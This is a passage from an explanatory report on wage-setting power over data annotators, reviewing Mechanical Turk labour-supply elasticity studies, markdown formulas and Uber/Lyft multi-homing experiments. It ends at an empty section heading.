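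Workers knew much less about requesters than requesters knew about them. Kingsley and colleagues, who drew on 317 survey responses and 48 interviews, describe a reputation system that rated only workers. Each worker had an approval rating, which determined what work they could get. The site did not show workers how often a requester rejected work, whether it answered messages or how reliably it paid. A requester could reject a task without giving a reason and sometimes kept the result. Workers got some of the missing information from Turkopticon, a browser extension that let them rate requesters and read one another's ratings.

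Kingsley and colleagues had already asked whether requesters held monopsony power in *Monopsony and the Crowd*, a 2014 working paper. In slides for a 2018 conference, Dube and colleagues objected to the paper's evidence on concentration, arguing that some requesters may post more tasks simply because they have more productive uses for the labour.

### Early estimates of the lowest acceptable wage

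Horton and Chilton (2010), in *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing*, tried to measure each worker's reservation wage, the lowest hourly pay that person would accept for a task. They paid people to click back and forth between two bars on a screen, in blocks of ten clicks, and let them stop whenever they liked. Each block paid less than the one before. With P̄ as the most that anyone could earn, total pay after y blocks was

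P(y) = P̄ × (1 − e^(−ky))

Horton and Chilton set k so that a worker earned half of P̄ in the first ten blocks. A worker who cares only about money and time should stop when the next block pays less than their time is worth to them. The reservation wage is therefore the pay for a block at the stopping point divided by the seconds it takes.

The median reservation wage was $1.38 an hour. At that wage, a 1% rise in pay increased the share of people willing to do the task by 0.43%, an elasticity of 0.43. The elasticity was 0.81 at the 25th percentile, about $0.32 an hour, and 0.28 at the 75th, about $2.88. It falls as pay rises because fewer people are still unwilling to do the task.

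The experiments also gave reasons to doubt the method. In one, Horton and Chilton randomly set the maximum at either 10 or 30 cents for 198 people. Under their formula, a worker with a fixed reservation wage should do about 16 more blocks when pay triples. The better-paid group did only 2.8 more on average (24.1 against 21.3), a difference within the margin of error. As a result, the method estimated a typical reservation wage of $1.56 an hour for the better-paid group and $0.71 for the other, although people had been assigned to the groups at random.

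Horton and Chilton suspected that some people were working towards a target sum. A third of the better-paid group stopped when their earnings were a multiple of five cents, compared with the 22% expected by chance. In a separate experiment with 92 people, they moved the bars further apart for half of the group. Each block took that half almost twice as long, but they completed about as many blocks as the others.

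Many of these workers evidently did not track their hourly pay closely. Requesters gain from this just as they gain from workers who enjoy the task, because in both cases workers stay when pay falls. But wage-setting power that depends on inattention may not last as long, since inattentive workers may respond to pay once somebody tells them what they earn.

### How quickly tasks disappeared

Dube and colleagues first studied task listings from two sources. The computer scientist Panos Ipeirotis had collected data on new batches from January 2014 to February 2016. From May 2016, the researchers' own program recorded every listing visible to a worker in the United States, first every 30 minutes and later every 10. Neither source recorded how many workers looked at a task and turned it down, so the researchers used the time a batch stayed on the site instead.

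Suppose workers come across a task at a constant rate λ and accept it with probability P. On average the task then waits 1/(λP) for a taker. If 1% more pay raises P by η%, it shortens the wait by about η%. This gives the regression

log(duration) = −η × log(reward) + ν + ε

The term ν stands for everything else about a batch that is related to both its reward and how long it stays posted, and ε is the remaining noise. A negative coefficient on log reward means a positive η.

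Without any adjustment, the coefficient was +0.19, which, taken literally, means that higher pay kept workers away. This is probably because the reward is a price per task, and tasks differ. A long survey pays more than a one-click image label, and it may also take longer to fill. Requesters who are in a hurry or have unpleasant work may also offer more.

Dube and colleagues first compared batches from the same requester, adjusting for the hour of posting and the time allowed. The coefficient fell to −0.07, with a standard error almost as large. They then used double machine learning, a method that removes the predictable part of both price and duration before comparing them:

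1. They described each batch by its size, time limit, required qualifications and requester's history, and by the words in its title, description and keywords. From about 800,000 words and short phrases they kept the 200 that best predicted reward or duration, and added broader summaries of the text.
2. They split the batches into two halves. On one half they trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict log reward and log duration from the description.
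3. They used these models to predict the reward and duration of batches in the other half, then swapped the halves. A model that predicts its own training data can memorise accidents in it, which would bias the estimate.
4. They subtracted each prediction from the actual value. What remained was the part of the price, and the part of the duration, that the description did not explain.
5. They regressed the unexplained duration on the unexplained price and averaged the results from the two halves.

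The coefficient was −0.084, with a standard error of 0.008, so η was about 0.08. If the model predicts that a batch will pay 10 cents and stay up for ten hours, but the requester pays 20 cents, the batch disappears after about 9.4 hours.

A requester's own average reward was by far the best predictor of what a batch paid, so the method mostly compares batches for which a requester paid more than usual with batches for which it paid less. Elasticity estimates for six kinds of task, including surveys and data validation, lay roughly between 0.04 and 0.12. The estimates varied more over time. In the working paper, they were 0.04 for 2014–2016, 0.17 for 2016–2017 and 0.08 for the last months of data. When Dube and colleagues reran the analysis for the conference, the overall estimate rose only to 0.10, but the estimate for the last months more than doubled, to 0.20.

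#### What the time on the site leaves out

A batch can disappear because workers finish it, the requester cancels it, or its deadline passes. Workers also see some tasks more often than others. Horton and Chilton had noticed that new tasks attracted more people, probably because workers could find them more easily when searching by date.

The program also missed batches that appeared and filled between two visits. Well-paid tasks are the most likely to fill that quickly, so those left in the data would be unusually slow to fill, and the estimate of η would be too low. In the working paper, however, the data with the longest gaps between visits give the highest elasticity, when they should give the lowest if missing batches were the main problem. The periods differ in other ways, but missing batches are unlikely to explain the whole result.

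The choice of control variables may be a more serious problem. The models' features included the average number of tasks workers completed per hour, the number still open when the program last recorded the batch, and the requester's average duration. Pay can affect all three. If higher pay makes workers finish tasks faster, a model that controls for the completion rate will attribute the shorter duration to that rate, and the estimated effect of pay will shrink. The results are consistent with this, since η was lowest for the 2014–2016 data, where the models explained 89% of the variation in duration, and higher for the later data, where they explained about half.

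### Randomising the price

Experiments avoid the problem of hidden differences between tasks. Dube and colleagues reviewed 18 earlier studies on Mechanical Turk and found five that had randomised pay in a usable way. Six of the rejected studies had posted batches at different prices one after another, so the workers who saw each price might have differed. Dube and colleagues also left out Horton and Chilton's study, which derived its elasticity from the estimated distribution of reservation wages rather than directly from acceptances at different prices.

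Three of the five experiments measured recruitment, meaning whether people took a task at all. They used what Dube and colleagues call a "honeypot" design. The experimenters posted an ordinary task at a fixed price and asked those who did it whether they wanted to hear about future work. They randomly divided the people who said yes into groups, then posted the same new task at several prices, using a little-known feature of the site to show each version to only one group. The task looked like any other listing, and workers could not see that others were offered a different price.

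The other two experiments measured retention, meaning whether workers who had finished one task would do more. Workers completed a first task at a fixed price, and the experimenters then offered them more work at a randomly chosen price.

| Task | What it measured | Pay offered | People | η (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot the difference | Recruitment | $0.50 or $1.50 | 600 | 0.05 (0.05) |
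| Classify product reviews | Recruitment | 3, 4 or 5 cents | 1,800 | 0.07 (0.09) |
| List uses for a brick | Recruitment | 0, 5 or 25 cents | 338 | 0.12 (0.04) |
| Transcribe a paragraph | Retention | 1, 5, 15 or 25 cents | 328 | 0.23 (0.03) |
| Tag pages of the 1850 census | Retention | 5 to 15 cents | 5,184 | 0.05 (0.03) |

Pooling the three recruitment experiments gave an η of 0.06, with a standard error of 0.03. The retention estimates ranged from about 0.05 to 0.24, depending on the experiment, the controls and whether the sample included everyone or only people who worked long hours mainly for money.

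#### One experiment by hand

In the product-review experiment by Yin, Gray and Suri, each group had 600 people. At 3 cents, 357 took the task, compared with 351 at 4 cents and 371 at 5 cents.

Going from 3 to 5 cents raises pay by 67% and the number of takers by 3.9%. For changes this large, economists usually compare logarithms:

η ≈ log(371/357) / log(5/3) = 0.038 / 0.511 = 0.075

Dube and colleagues' regression on all three groups gives an elasticity of 0.072, with a standard error of 0.094 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.26. The experiment therefore does not show that pay had any effect, but it makes an elasticity of 1 or 2 very unlikely. If η were 2, a requester that cut pay from 5 cents to 3 would lose about 64% of its workers, leaving about 134 of the 371. In the experiment, 357 people accepted at 3 cents.

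#### Why retention depends on the price range

Horton, Rand and Zeckhauser ran the transcription experiment, which they describe in *The Online Laboratory* (2010). They paid people 30 cents to answer some questions and copy out a paragraph of Adam Smith that had been machine-translated into Tagalog. They then offered each person a random price to copy one more paragraph. Among the 302 people in their table, 48% of those offered 1 cent accepted, compared with 76% at 5 cents, 94% at 15 cents and 92% at 25 cents.

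Between 1 and 5 cents, these shares imply an elasticity of about 0.29. Between 15 and 25 cents, it is essentially zero because almost everyone had already accepted. An average across the whole range therefore depends heavily on which prices the experimenter chose. Dube, Manning and Naidu offered at least 5 cents in the census experiment, which they ran to study how workers react to round prices, and found a smaller response. The tasks and workers also differed, so the price range may not be the only reason.

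The same acceptances imply a median reservation wage of $0.14 an hour, a tenth of what Horton and Chilton found on the same site in the same year. People who have read the instructions and practised on one paragraph may do another for very little pay, so their willingness to continue is weaker evidence of the wage needed to attract someone new to the task.

#### Adding or averaging

Dube and colleagues summarise the five experiments with an average of 0.14, weighted towards the more precise estimates. Recomputing this average from the published figures gives about 0.12, with more than 60% of the weight on the two retention experiments.

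A requester that raises the pay for every task in a batch attracts more workers (recruitment), and each of them may also do more tasks (retention). In the model in the working paper's appendix, the elasticities of these two responses add up. With 0.06 for recruitment and 0.05 to 0.24 for retention, the total is between about 0.11 and 0.30. This range is still very low, but it is probably a better guide than the average to the elasticity that a requester with a large batch faced.

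### Who took part, and for how little

Two features of the recruitment experiments would make η look too low. First, everyone in them had said they wanted to hear about more work, so they may have been keener than the average worker and less choosy about pay. Second, people outside the group in a honeypot experiment could not see the task, however much it paid. On the open site, word of a well-paid task could spread through the forums where Kingsley and colleagues found almost half of their workers.

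In the brick experiment, by Hsieh and Kocielnik, 68 of the 131 people who saw a price of zero took the task anyway. At 5 cents, 52 of 89 accepted, and at 25 cents, 82 of 118 did. If the elasticity of supply were constant and positive, nobody would work for nothing. The people who accepted at zero were responding to something other than the posted reward. Thinking of uses for a brick may be mildly entertaining, some people may have hoped for a bonus, and an approved task could improve a worker's record.

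Choices over pennies may therefore reveal little about how workers respond to larger differences in pay. The gap between 3 and 5 cents is worth less than a minute of time at Horton and Chilton's median reservation wage, and many people would not bother to think about it. Someone who ignores two cents on one task might still leave a requester that underpaid by 25% all year.

Dropping the unpaid group from the brick experiment hardly matters, since acceptances at 5 and 25 cents alone imply an η of 0.11. Small stakes cannot be the only explanation for the low elasticities either. In the spot-the-difference experiment, Ho and co-authors tripled pay for one short task from $0.50 to $1.50 and still found an elasticity of only 0.05, although that experiment was also a single offer from a requester the workers barely knew.

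Experiments may also make workers look more responsive than they are. Adamo and Cantarella (2026), in *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't*, studied 1,632 people in Britain who worked on Prolific, a site where researchers post paid studies. They asked participants about their expected and actual earnings in a recent working week, and compared the answers with platform records. Most participants also did an emoji-finding task at randomly varied pay. People reacted to unexpected pay changes much less in their ordinary work than in the experiment, but those who remembered their earnings accurately reacted about equally in both.

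So a price that an experimenter displays prominently may get a stronger response than the same price in a normal week. That would make experimental elasticities too high, whereas the honeypot design is prone to errors that make them too low. The comparison with Mechanical Turk is loose, because Adamo and Cantarella measured how much people worked overall, not whether they switched between requesters, and because Mechanical Turk's listings displayed the price of every task.

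### What the agreement between methods is worth

Dube and colleagues respond to doubts about either method mainly by pointing out that the two agree. The estimated η was 0.08 from the listings and 0.06 from the recruitment experiments. Requesters chose the prices in the listings for their own reasons, whereas prices in the experiments were assigned at random. If hidden differences between tasks had badly distorted the listings estimate, there would be no obvious reason for it to be so close to the experimental one.

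The estimates from the listings and the experiments match less closely than they appear to. In the working paper, the estimates from the listings range from 0.04 to 0.17, depending on the period, and the confidence interval for the pooled experiments runs from just above zero to about 0.12. Both figures could also agree and still be too low for separate reasons, the listings because of the control variables and the experiments because of their closed groups of volunteers.

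The publication bias that Sokolova and Sorensen found elsewhere is less likely here. Of the five original teams, only Dube, Manning and Naidu recognised that they had estimated the supply of labour to a single task, so the other four had no reason to withhold an elasticity with the wrong sign.

The main estimate would have to be too low by a factor of about 20 for η to reach 2. None of the biases looks that large, and even Horton and Chilton's highest figure, for very low pay, was 0.81. There is strong evidence that a requester could cut the price of a task and lose few workers in the short run, but much weaker evidence on whether η was 0.1 or 0.4. Dube and colleagues infer from the low estimates that workers received less than 20% of their productivity, an inference that also requires assumptions about how requesters set prices.

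The largest gap in the evidence is how labour supply responded to pay over the long run. In *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, an October 2026 article for the magazine In These Times, Krista Pawloski describes taking badly paid tasks when she started in 2008 and becoming more selective once she depended on the income. She later helped run Turkopticon, which collected more than half a million reviews of requesters. A requester that paid poorly month after month could get a bad reputation, and workers could learn to avoid it. An experiment that posts one task for a few days does not capture that response, so the elasticity over a year may well have been higher.

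### Mechanical Turk after 2017

Amazon blocked Dube and colleagues' program in August 2017, which ended their data collection. By the time they published the working paper, Amazon had also begun to let requesters target "premium" categories of workers. This let requesters offer different prices to different people, which weakens the assumption of one posted rate. In 2018, Amazon tried to reposition the site as an annotation tool within SageMaker, its service for building AI models, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*.

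A 2023 study by researchers in Switzerland, cited by The Next Web, found that up to 46% of workers were using AI models to complete their tasks. A worker who passes a task to a chatbot spends less time on it and may accept a lower price, so the 2014–2017 supply curve may have been out of date even before the site closed.

Pawloski says Amazon had been withdrawing gradually for years while Outlier, Appen, Mercor, Telus and Prolific gained market share. Amazon stopped accepting new customers on July 30, 2026 and shut the site two months later. According to The Next Web, the newer firms sell curated workforces and expert annotation.

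## Does a low elasticity mean that annotators are paid far below the value of their work?

Dube and colleagues inferred that Mechanical Turk workers were paid less than 20% of the value they produced. They did not measure that value, but calculated the share from their elasticities, using a formula that assumes requesters fully use their wage-setting power.

Under the simple rule, the average η of 0.14 from the five experiments implies that workers receive 12% of their MRP. They would receive 20% if η were 0.25. Horton and Chilton's estimate of 0.43, at the median reservation wage, implies 30%.

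### A formula for recruitment and retention

In the appendix to their working paper, Dube and colleagues derive a formula that treats recruitment and retention separately. Their requester pays w1 to attract a worker to a batch and w2 to get the worker to do a further task. If the finished work is worth p, the requester chooses both payments to maximise

(p − w1 − w2) × P1(w1) × P2(w2)

P1 is the probability that a worker joins the batch, and P2 is the probability that someone who has joined continues. An extra cent on w1 reduces the profit on every finished job by a cent but brings in more workers. The requester raises w1 until the two effects balance, and does the same with w2. Writing η1 for the recruitment elasticity and η2 for the retention elasticity, this gives

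w1 = η1 × (p − w1 − w2)

w2 = η2 × (p − w1 − w2)

Adding the two lines and rearranging gives the share of the value that the worker receives:

(w1 + w2)/p = (η1 + η2)/(1 + η1 + η2)

This is the simple rule with the two elasticities added together. If the work is worth $1, η1 is 0.06 and η2 is 0.24, the requester pays the worker about 23 cents, of which about 5 cents is to recruit and 18 cents is to retain.

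The experiments imply a range of 10% to 20%. Retention estimates for people who worked on the site more than ten hours a week, mainly for money, give 15% to 21%. "Less than 20%" is therefore a fair summary, though not a strict upper limit.

The calculation relies heavily on the assumption that requesters maximise profit. With an η of 0.14, a requester that cut its prices by 10% would lose only about 1.5% of its labour, so the cut would raise profits unless the lost labour was worth about eight times what it cost. The conclusion that the work is worth about eight times its price follows from assuming that requesters have already made every profitable cut. But perhaps the work was worth much less and requesters paid more than they had to.

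### Do requesters look for the most profitable price?

Many requesters on Mechanical Turk seem not to have calculated carefully, judging by the prices they set. Dube, Manning and Naidu (2025), in *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers*, examined more than 350,000 batches of tasks. The most common reward was 30 cents, followed by 5, 50, 10 and 40 cents and $1.00.

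Round prices could still be the most profitable if workers had left-digit bias, seeing 99 cents as much less than a dollar. Labour supply would then jump at $1.00. Dube, Manning and Naidu looked for such a jump at 10 cents in their census experiment and at $1.00 in another in 2022. They found none at either price, although η was again very low, between 0.14 and 0.21 among experienced workers who worked for the money. They concluded that the rounding came from the requesters.

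They also worked out what rounding costs. If ω is the proportional gap between the round price and the most profitable one, the share of profit lost is approximately

½ × η × (1 + η) × ω²

On Mechanical Turk, Dube, Manning and Naidu found that requesters who rounded to $1.00 set prices up to 18% away from what they would otherwise have chosen. At such a low η, this cost them only about 0.3% of their profit. If η were 2, the same error would cost about 10%.

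When η is 0.14, a requester loses little profit even if it sets a price far from the most profitable one. Under the model's assumptions, paying twice that price reduces its profit by about 5% and gives the worker 25% of the MRP, while paying half reduces its profit by about 3% and gives the worker 6%. A lower η gives a requester more power, but it also makes the rule less reliable for predicting what the requester will actually pay.

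The 2018 working paper cites an earlier version of this research as a sign that requesters were exploiting their power fully. That overstates what the research shows, because the calculation assumes that the price a requester would have chosen without rounding was the most profitable one. It therefore cannot test whether that price was too high or too low.

Rounding alone probably makes little difference to average pay. In payroll data from three American states, employers who paid exactly $10.00 had rounded up about as often as down. Other practices push pay in one direction. Some research funders, including the Russell Sage Foundation, set minimum rates for crowdsourced work. A requester that needs 500 survey responses by Friday may also pick a price it expects will fill the batch in time, whatever the survey is worth.

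Employers can also start to use wage-setting power they already had. Caldwell and colleagues cite research by Acemoglu and co-authors on companies that hired managers with business degrees. Wages fell, more workers quit and profits rose, while productivity stayed the same. A platform that hired people to optimise its rates could similarly widen its markdown without any change in η.

### When pay also buys careful work

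The simple rule treats every hour of labour as equally good, but clients also care how carefully annotators work, for example whether they read the instructions. If better pay makes annotators more careful, an employer has a reason not to cut pay even when few workers would leave.

Caldwell and colleagues combine this idea with monopsony in a model they name "monergony", from the Greek for work. In their model, careful work costs the worker an effort c. The employer catches a careless worker with probability P and dismisses them, and the worker then falls back on their next-best option, worth b. Working carefully yields w − c. Working carelessly yields w if the worker gets away with it and b if not. A worker is therefore careful only if

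w − c ≥ (1 − P) × w + P × b

which simplifies to

w ≥ b + c/P

The term c/P, which Caldwell and colleagues write as φ, is the premium that makes care worthwhile. Suppose labelling an image carefully takes 2 cents' worth of effort and the requester detects a quarter of careless work. The premium is then 2/0.25 = 8 cents. An annotator whose next-best option is worth 5 cents will accept any price above 5 cents, but will take care only at 13 cents or more.

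What this does to the markdown depends on whether the employer can tell in advance who will be careful. If it can, it takes on only those people, and the wage is

w = η/(1+η) × MRP + φ/(1+η)

The first term is the simple rule, and the second is an addition for care. If a careful label is worth 30 cents and η is 0.1, the simple rule gives a price of 2.7 cents. The 8-cent premium raises the price by 7.3 cents, to 10 cents. The worker's share rises from 9% to 33% with no change in η.

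If the employer cannot tell, some of the people it takes on will be careless. Let e be the proportion who are careful, and ε the percentage change in e when pay rises by 1%. Rearranging the equation that Caldwell and colleagues derive for this case gives

w = (η + ε)/(1 + η) × e × MRP

Here e × MRP is the value of the average worker's output. With an η of 0.1 and an ε of 0.3, workers receive 36% of that value. But ε can be negative, because higher pay may attract a disproportionate number of people who intend to rush. With the same η and an ε of −0.05, the share falls below 5%. If ε reaches 1, the markdown disappears. The employer then sets pay to get careful work, and may turn away people who would gladly take the job at that rate.

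The evidence on the size of ε differs between jobs. Caldwell and colleagues cite a study by Emanuel and Harrington of a large warehouse company, where higher starting pay reduced departures and raised productivity. On Mechanical Turk, the census experiment found no such effect on quality, measured by whether a person tagged at least one of two images correctly. A 1% rise in pay lowered the share who did so by about 0.01%, with a standard error of about the same size.

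With an η of 0.1, the formula gives a share between 6% and 11% over the plausible range of that estimate. Pay for this task is therefore still far below the value of the work, even after accounting for effort. The site's rules may partly explain this, since the threat of rejection gave workers a reason to be careful even when pay was low.

The measure was also crude, and the task was easy. Someone who writes a worked physics solution or compares two long legal answers can save far more effort by being careless, and a client may find the errors harder to spot. Both differences would increase φ. One experiment on spotting marks in a census column is weak evidence about such work, where care could account for a large part of the pay.

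### Flexibility, interest and unpleasant tasks

People may accept low pay for annotation because they can do it at home, at any hour, or because they find it interesting. In the brick experiment on Mechanical Turk, more than half of the people offered no pay accepted the task. A markdown on pay can therefore differ from the worker's loss on the job as a whole.

Caldwell and colleagues explain that an employer with monopsony power marks down the total value of a job, including its conditions. Suppose an hour of annotation earns the employer $30 and a 1% rise in the job's total value attracts 2% more labour. The table compares three versions of the job, assuming the conditions cost the employer nothing.

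| Conditions | Pay per hour | Share of MRP paid | η measured from pay | Total value to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible, worth $6 an hour to the worker | $18 | 60% | 1.5 | $24 |
| Neutral | $20 | 67% | 2 | $20 |
| Distressing, with a cost of $6 an hour to the worker | $22 | 73% | 2.75 | $16 |

The simple rule still gives the right share of the MRP in each row. For instance, it implies that workers receive 60% when η is 1.5. But the rule is a poor guide to how well off workers are. Those in the flexible job have the lowest pay but the most valuable job, while those who review distressing material have the worst job despite the smallest markdown on pay. Counting conditions as well as pay, each group receives two thirds of the combined value of the work and its conditions.

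This does not justify assuming that flexibility makes up for low pay. Caldwell and colleagues report that ordinary employers that pay well usually offer conditions at least as good as those elsewhere. Employers also have the most reason to improve the conditions that matter to workers who might leave. They cite Sharma's research on Brazilian textile firms, which offered too little of what women valued, probably because women were less likely to leave. In annotation, someone who can only work while a child sleeps may value flexible hours highly and have little influence over other conditions.

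The platform may not keep the whole markdown as profit either. It may spend some of it on advertising for annotators and testing them, and workers do not receive that money as pay.

### One rate for annotators of differing productivity

Posted rates cause a further problem because two annotators on the same project may be paid the same rate even though one produces far better work. If the better annotators differ from the others in how likely they are to leave, the average elasticity gives the wrong average markdown.

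Caldwell and colleagues give the correction. With A for a worker's MRP and averages taken over the people employed:

(average A − w)/w = 1/(average η) − Cov(η, A)/(average η × w)

The left side divides the gap by the wage instead of by the MRP. Cov(η, A), the covariance between elasticity and productivity, is positive if more productive workers respond more strongly to pay.

Suppose a project has two equally large groups of annotators. The first produces work worth $30 an hour and the second $18, for an average of $24. The average η is 2, so the simple rule gives a wage of $16 and a markdown of 33%.

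If the more productive group has an η of 3 and the other an η of 1, the most profitable wage is $18. The employer pays more because a low rate would drive away its best annotators. The average markdown is 25%, but the more productive group has a markdown of 40% and the other is paid the full value of its work. Swapping the two elasticities lowers the wage to $14 and raises the average markdown to 42%.

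Either pattern is plausible in annotation. A good programmer who labels code may have many other ways to earn money, whereas an experienced annotator may have a record on one platform that doesn't count on others. The Mechanical Turk experiments do not settle which pattern holds, because among people who worked long hours mainly for money, the retention elasticity was higher than average in the census experiment and slightly lower than average in the transcription experiment. Experience is also only a rough proxy for productivity.

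An employer that can identify the groups and set their pay separately will usually do so. The group that is less likely to leave then has the larger markdown.

### What is a label worth?

All of these corrections still infer the value of the work from pay. A direct check would need the MRP itself, which for a label is the extra revenue the client earns from having it. This revenue is hard to observe for several reasons.

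The value of a label depends on what other data the developer has. Suppose a developer earns an extra $100,000 each time it doubles the size of its dataset. Going from 100,000 labels to 200,000 is worth $1 per additional label. Going from one million to two million is worth 10 cents per additional label, although the annotators do the same work. A label on a rare case, such as a wheelchair user crossing at night, may be worth much more than one on another ordinary pedestrian. If three people label the same image as a check, the third label is valuable mainly when the first two disagree.

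This example also shows the difference between the average value of a label and its marginal value. Even a perfectly competitive client would stop buying when one more label was worth no more than its price. The earlier labels would be worth more to it, so annotators would receive less than the average value of their work. That gap is not a markdown, but someone who compared an AI company's total revenue with its annotation bill would mistake it for one.

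Labels also generate no revenue without computing power and engineers. If removing either the labels or the chips would make a model fail, all its revenue depends on each, so adding the two contributions would count the same revenue twice. A developer could train the model with and without a particular batch of labels, but this would be expensive, and the developer would still have to estimate how the change in accuracy affects sales. Revenue may come years later, from several models trained on the same data. Academics who used Mechanical Turk often earned no revenue from the labels.

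The production-function method is hard to apply to clients because it requires records of labour, other inputs and output from comparable firms. There are few large AI developers, and they buy much of their annotation as a service, so those annotators do not appear on their payrolls.

The method is more promising for a platform, whose output is what it sells to clients. But researchers would still have to separate the platform's power over clients from its power over annotators. Changes in technology can also bias the estimates. If a platform introduces software that labels the easy images first, the same hour of human work produces a different quantity and mix of labels.

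A markdown estimated this way would at least be independent evidence, provided researchers did not calculate it from an assumed η. Comparing it with an experimental elasticity would test the wage rule. Production-function studies in other industries tend to imply somewhat higher elasticities than studies that vary pay. Caldwell and colleagues suggest that employers may be paying extra for effort, which would make the markdown smaller than η alone implies.

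### The direction of the errors

An elasticity measures only how much labour an employer would lose by paying less. To calculate a markdown from it, researchers also need to know how the employer sets pay, how pay affects quality and whether more productive workers respond differently to pay changes. The table shows which way the simple rule errs when it ignores each factor.

| What the simple rule ignores | Markdown it gives |
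|---|---|
| Workers respond more over a year than over a few days | Too large |
| The employer pays more than the most profitable rate | Too large |
| The employer pays less than the most profitable rate | Too small |
| Higher pay brings more careful work | Too large |
| Higher pay attracts more careless workers | Too small |
| More productive workers respond more to pay | Too large |
| More productive workers respond less to pay | Too small |
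| Workers value the conditions | Right for pay, but larger than the markdown on the whole job |
| Workers dislike the conditions | Right for pay, but smaller than the markdown on the whole job |

For Mechanical Turk, the best-supported complications are slow responses and minimum rates, and both make the calculated markdown too large. If η were 0.4 instead of 0.14, the workers' share would rise from 12% to 29%. If requesters also paid 50% more than the most profitable price, the share would be 43%.

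Requesters that cared about profit are unlikely to have paid much higher shares. A requester that paid workers 80% of what their labels were worth would give up about 70% of its potential profit at an η of 0.14, and nearly 60% at an η of 0.4. A grant-funded university researcher who cared about fair pay might accept that, but a company buying millions of labels probably would not. Commercial requesters therefore probably paid well below the value of the marginal label, although we cannot tell from the evidence whether workers received a tenth of that value or closer to half.

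## What changes when annotators can work on several platforms?

When a platform that sets its own rates cuts pay, annotators with an account elsewhere can shift more of their time to the other platform without quitting. Economists call working through two or more platforms in the same period multi-homing. It should raise the labour-supply elasticity facing each platform, but it also makes that elasticity harder to measure.

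### Where the extra hours come from

Suppose an annotator works 12 hours a week on platform A and 8 on platform B. Platform A raises its pay by 10%, and she switches to 15 hours on A and 6 on B. Her hours on A have risen by 25%, so η is 2.5. Two of the three extra hours came from B and one came from leisure or other work.

In general, with h for hours on the platform, r for hours on its rivals and H for the total:

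η = (w/h) × dH/dw − (w/h) × dr/dw

The first term, 0.83 in this example, is the market-hours part, and the remaining 1.67 is the substitution part. When only one platform changes its pay, it gains or loses both kinds of hours, so the simple rule uses their sum. If B matches the raise, only the market-hours part remains.

Platform A's records show only that her hours there rose from 12 to 15. They would look the same if she had given up three hours of television and kept all her hours on B.

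Counting accounts does not show how much labour moves between platforms. If platform A cuts its pay and an annotator moves ten of her 12 hours to platform B, A loses most of her labour but her account there stays active. A study of departures would record no departure. Adding up the accounts on both platforms would count her twice, and several people may share one account. Fisher (2024) adds that the workers on any one platform may be unusual, because that platform's features attracted them.

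Logged hours can also be misleading. A ride-hailing driver loses nothing by staying online, does not have to accept a trip, and may be online with a competitor at the same time. An annotator can likewise keep two platforms' task pages open and work on whichever offers a task first.

### Uber drivers with and without Lyft

The best evidence on the split comes from ride-hailing. Caldwell and Oehlsen (2026), in *Outside Options and Labor Supply*, combined randomised pay offers to Uber drivers with differences in whether they could also drive for Lyft, Uber's main American rival. Access to Lyft nearly doubled the labour-supply elasticity facing Uber and cut the implied markdown from 68% to about 50%.

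Under the simple rule, η equals (1 − markdown)/markdown. A markdown of 68% gives an η of 0.32/0.68, or 0.47, and a markdown of 50% gives an η of 1.0, roughly double. If Caldwell and Oehlsen had divided by the wage instead of the MRP, the same percentages would imply elasticities of 1.5 and 2.0, an increase of only about a third.

*Monopsony and the Gender Wage Gap* (Caldwell and Oehlsen, 2018) describes the experiments in detail. They took place in 2016 and 2017. Uber normally kept 20% to 28% of each driver's trip receipts. It offered randomly chosen drivers one week without this fee, which raised their pay by 25% to 39%. Half of the drivers received the offer a week before the other half, so the researchers could compare the two groups. About 60% accepted. Keen drivers may have been more likely to accept, so the researchers used the random offer, not the driver's decision, as the source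 of variation in pay.

Access to Lyft varied for two reasons. Lyft did not operate in Houston during the first experiment there, in spring 2017. In Boston, Lyft required cars from 2004 or later while Uber accepted cars from 2001 or later, so drivers with cars from 2001 to 2003 could work only for Uber.

| Estimate | Elasticity (standard error) | Markdown under the simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 version, drivers without access to Lyft | 0.84 (0.11) | 54% |
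| 2018 version, drivers with access to Lyft | 1.28 (0.12) | 44% |
| 2026 version, without a rival | About 0.47 | 68% |
| 2026 version, with one rival | About 1.0 | About 50% |

The sample may explain much of the gap between 0.84 and 0.47. The researchers included far more women than a random sample would, and women changed their total hours about twice as much as men did. In one set of 2018 estimates for the fee-free week in Houston, the elasticity was 0.43 for men and 0.75 for women. Since more than 85% of Uber's drivers were men, weighting the two figures by each sex's share of drivers gives 0.48. The 0.84 estimate also appears to include later offers in which drivers paid in advance for a week with a lower fee or none. The drivers who accepted them were unusually responsive to pay.

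#### Why the older figures of 2 to 4 are not comparable

The 2018 version also contains "firm substitution elasticities" of 2.7 for men and 4.0 for women, which suggest much stronger competition. But these measure how far a driver's hours on other platforms fall when Uber raises its pay by 1%. The calculation is

fall in rival hours = (φ × η − ε)/(1 − φ)

where φ is Uber's share of the driver's ride-hailing work, η is the elasticity for drivers with access to Lyft, and ε is the elasticity for those without it. The elasticities come from a bonus programme in one large city. Uber offered higher or lower bonuses, effectively at random, to drivers who completed a set number of trips. For men, η was 1.367 and ε was 1.080. With φ at 0.93, a figure from an earlier study, the result is 2.7.

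Rival hours are then only about a thirteenth of Uber hours, so a 2.7% fall in rival hours adds 0.2% to the hours Uber receives. Putting 2.7 into the simple rule gives a markdown of 27%, but the correct markdown for these drivers is 42%.

The substitution estimates are also very imprecise, with standard errors of 2.6 for men and 4.6 for women, and they depend heavily on φ. Caldwell and Oehlsen's own experiments suggested that men did about 54% of their ride-hailing work for Uber. With that share as φ, the same formula implies that drivers work more for Lyft when Uber raises its pay, which makes little sense.

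#### How secure is the doubling?

The bonus programme also supports the view that drivers respond more to pay when they can work for a rival, but the effect was smaller than in the main experiments. Access to Lyft raised the elasticity by 27% for men and 44% for women. In the main experiments, most drivers without access to Lyft were in Houston and all those with access were in Boston, so part of the gap between the two groups may reflect differences between the cities.

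Lyft's return to Houston in May 2017 allowed a comparison within one city. The researchers ran another experiment there that autumn but excluded it from their main 2018 estimates because of implementation problems. Including it lowers the elasticity for drivers with access to Lyft from 1.28 to 0.95, and the difference from drivers without access is no longer statistically significant. There is therefore stronger evidence that a rival raises η than that it doubles it.

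### The case for nearly flat supply

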